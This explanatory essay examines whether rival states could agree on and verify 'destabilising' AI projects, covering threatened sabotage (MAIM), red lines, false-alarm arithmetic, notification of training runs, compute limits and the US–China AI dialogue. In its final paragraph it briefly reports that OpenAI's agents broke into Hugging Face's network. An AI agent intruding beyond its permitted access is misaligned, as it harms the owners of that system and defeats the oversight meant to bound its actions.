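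## Whether states could agree on what a destabilising AI project is

A government can regulate its own developers and still worry about a rival's. It could decide which AI projects would be dangerous in a rival's hands and threaten to stop them, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes. The paper applies the word "destabilising" to AI projects much as Schelling's generation applied it to missiles.

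### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that had it alone might develop weapons that could defeat everyone else's, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the AI peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to wreck the project before it was finished. A government that expects this has less reason to start such a project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

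The threats escalate in steps. A state might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible at present because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security.

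The mechanism is closer to a preventive strike than to mutual assured destruction, which its name echoes, because a state acts on what a rival's project might become. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They accept that the mechanism is dangerous, but argue that the race for superintelligence creates the danger and that agreed steps are better than improvised attacks.

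### What a rival would have to see

Their main example of a destabilising project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. A company whose engineers use AI to write code would not qualify.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. It says the appendix to the original paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack among its "critical capabilities". If states also treated those capabilities as triggers, a model such as OpenAI's Astra might already count as destabilising.

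A recursion is harder to observe than a missile because it is an activity, and the same chips can do research one day and answer customers' questions the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to tell these uses apart, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. A rival would need to know how many AI agents were doing research and how much of the work people still did, which satellite images of a building and its power supply don't show. Anthropic found it hard to judge how much AI had sped up its own research, even with full access to its records, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information.

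### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI research can approach full automation gradually. If AI does 40% of a laboratory's research unaided and that share rises by three percentage points a month, it will reach 100% after 20 months, but no single month will stand out as the time to attack.

MIRI objects that a line at full automation is also about as late as a line could be. If the line were moved back to the models that make automation possible, a company could cross it without meaning to. A model trained to be better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task.

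Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. They think "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is too vague a term to serve as the line, but that governments could start with a rough one and make it clearer through talks. If talks failed, the first acts of sabotage would show that a rival had crossed the line.

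The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it seems, because a rival may not know that a recursion has happened. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, so the only vague part is how much damage is too much.

They also say that sabotage can send a message, which is in tension with their claim that it can deter even if nobody can tell who did it. A company whose chips fail mysteriously may blame the supplier. Even if it suspects a foreign government, it has to guess which one, and which of the company's projects that government objected to.

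Wildeford and Delaney argue that American nuclear policy could deter China from sabotaging an American data centre, because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If so, the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja admire protects AI projects as well as power grids.

### False alarms and missed projects

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), focuses on what intelligence services would get wrong. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Research also takes place at many sites, and a breakthrough might come before anyone has pieced the evidence together.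 Spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

A state could start a conflict by mistaking an ordinary cloud computing project for a recursion, or end up at its rival's mercy by missing a real one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a recursion. An intelligence service would detect a real one 90% of the time and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If it raises the alarm, the chance of a real recursion is still only about 32%. But if a leader thinks missing a recursion would be 20 times as bad as attacking needlessly, attacking is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 4.8%. The leader would therefore attack on every alarm, and in about two out of three cases the rival would not have been running a recursion.

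Without any monitoring, the same leader would still face a 5% chance of a recursion, which is just enough to justify attacking at once. This imperfect monitoring would raise no alarm 86% of the time. In those cases, the chance of a recursion would fall to about 0.6%, so the leader could wait. The example supports Arnold's point about how often attacks would be mistaken. It also supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence and that better transparency would make preventive attacks less likely.

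That transparency is hard to get. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would have to threaten a response to something it could not detect without the inspections. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

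Even a well-aimed attack might only delay a project, because the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. The sample of games is small, but it is a reason to doubt that sabotage could guarantee that a project fails.

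The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a government and the project costs 5. If the only penalty is losing the project, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5%. If the government also expects attacks on other targets that would do 50 worth of damage, whether or not the project succeeds, that chance has to be above 55%. Threatening these wider attacks is a much better deterrent, but it is also much closer to war.

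Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection it could have spent on research, and might choose less risky methods. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other states would learn something about its intentions.

Two of the RAND analysts have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, an approach inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

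The two camps therefore disagree about protecting AI projects. Defenders of MAIM advise states not to harden them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, while under the RAND approach, resilience is a source of stability. Hardening a data centre might protect the ability to retaliate, as hardening a missile silo does, or it might protect a bid for dominance. Governments that disagree about which of these purposes a data centre serves will not agree on whether hardening it is stabilising.

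### Dodge and Hochberg's objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that trying to control AI like a weapon is a category error, because arms control counts weapons and sets a ceiling, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing power, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections and ceilings cannot deal with any of these.

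They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it. The rest of the essay is more about politics, in the tradition of Payne and Gray. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and they think China wants a treaty because it is behind. Their evidence includes German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They argue that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing.

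Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspecting a finished model would not show how its owner will use it. But their own policy depends on tracking hardware, and if the United States can track restricted chips, it can learn something about whether another state is keeping to a limit. They admit that some restricted chips still get past the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use such chips through cloud services. These cases show that counting chips is hard, which is a problem for export controls as well as treaties.

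Verifying a treaty would also require knowing what the chips were doing, and the nuclear comparison supports Dodge and Hochberg on this point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a model can do from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that other experts would generally accept.

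### Warning a rival before a large training run

States could also agree to notify each other of AI projects without deciding which ones are dangerous. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of computing on chips covered by the agreement. Each could still build whatever it liked, but an undeclared run above that amount would be a violation. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

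Reciprocal warning is easier to accept than a ceiling, but only if both governments expect the race to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead would be decisive, the leader has little reason to warn anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the opposite, that one state could gain lasting dominance. Deterrence by sabotage and reciprocal warning therefore depend on different forecasts, and a government unsure which forecast is right will find it hard to commit to either.

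The records would also have to arrive in time. If a training run takes 90 days and companies report their chip use 30 days after each quarter ends, a secret run that starts on the first day of a quarter will finish about a month before the report is due. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenges. A state might also split a run across several sites. If five sites each do 30% of the threshold amount, none of them has to declare anything, although the whole run is one and a half times the threshold.

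He worries most that better monitoring could make agreement harder. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could learn from the same information how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. The inspected government would respond by releasing less. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which critics at home would use to demand more intrusive inspections.

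Daley draws a warning from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no instrument could show how many inspections were enough. Opponents of a ban also exploited real scientific questions, such as whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

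He suggests designing the monitoring so that it reveals only what the agreement requires and the inspected state can check what it has revealed. Researchers have tested ways to do this on six limited tasks, though not against a determined state. A joint group of scientists could also test the methods before governments commit. The group that did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

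### Limits on computing, and agreed principles

MIRI prefers a stricter rule that applies earlier, with red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would avoid having to identify the dangerous capability, which even developers cannot always predict. Factories and large data centres are also much easier to find than automated research. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike.

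MIRI wants the rule to prevent advanced AI altogether, and acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's benefits. A government that sees AI as a source of growth and military power would give up far more than it would under an agreement to declare its training runs. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

Others begin with principles. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes a conference in April 2026 at Pacific Grove, California, where more than 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities and American national laboratories discussed nuclear and biological risks. The organisers named the process after the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They later released seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control and that AI must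 not enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

These are statements about use, which fits Shaw and colleagues' view that the threat depends far less on the model than on its user, the information it can access and the decisions it may influence. States can accept them without revealing anything. But none of the seven, as Shaw and colleagues list them, specifies a quantity to measure, so a government could endorse them all without learning anything about its rival. Shaw and colleagues call for shared standards and thresholds, which the process has not yet produced. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027.

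The table compares what each proposal would ask of a rival.

| Proposal | What states would measure | What a rival would disclose | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Whether AI is doing research without people | Nothing at first; later, inspectors would visit data centres | Research methods worth copying, and where an attack would do most damage |
| Warning of training runs | Computing used on covered chips | Planned large runs and records of chip use | How fast the country can mobilise computing, and which sites do secret work |
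| Limits on chips or data centres | Factory output and the number of chips at each site | The location and size of factories and data centres | Industrial capacity, and targets for an attack |
| Asilomar principles | No agreed quantity | Nothing specific | Little, unless states add inspections |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

In July 2025 the United States and China published competing plans for AI. The American plan was about winning a race, while China's called for international cooperation. China's premier also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to write the rules to China's advantage. Existing treaties have not produced agreement on AI either. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft final document and still failed to agree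 on the document.

The United States and China moved closer in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September, the United States announced that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but China said only that it valued the American use of it.

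A channel for discussing AI incidents can be useful even if states have not agreed on what a destabilising project is. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Agreeing on which projects justify sabotage, or even which training runs to declare, would be much harder, since the American and Chinese governments do not yet use the same name for their talks.
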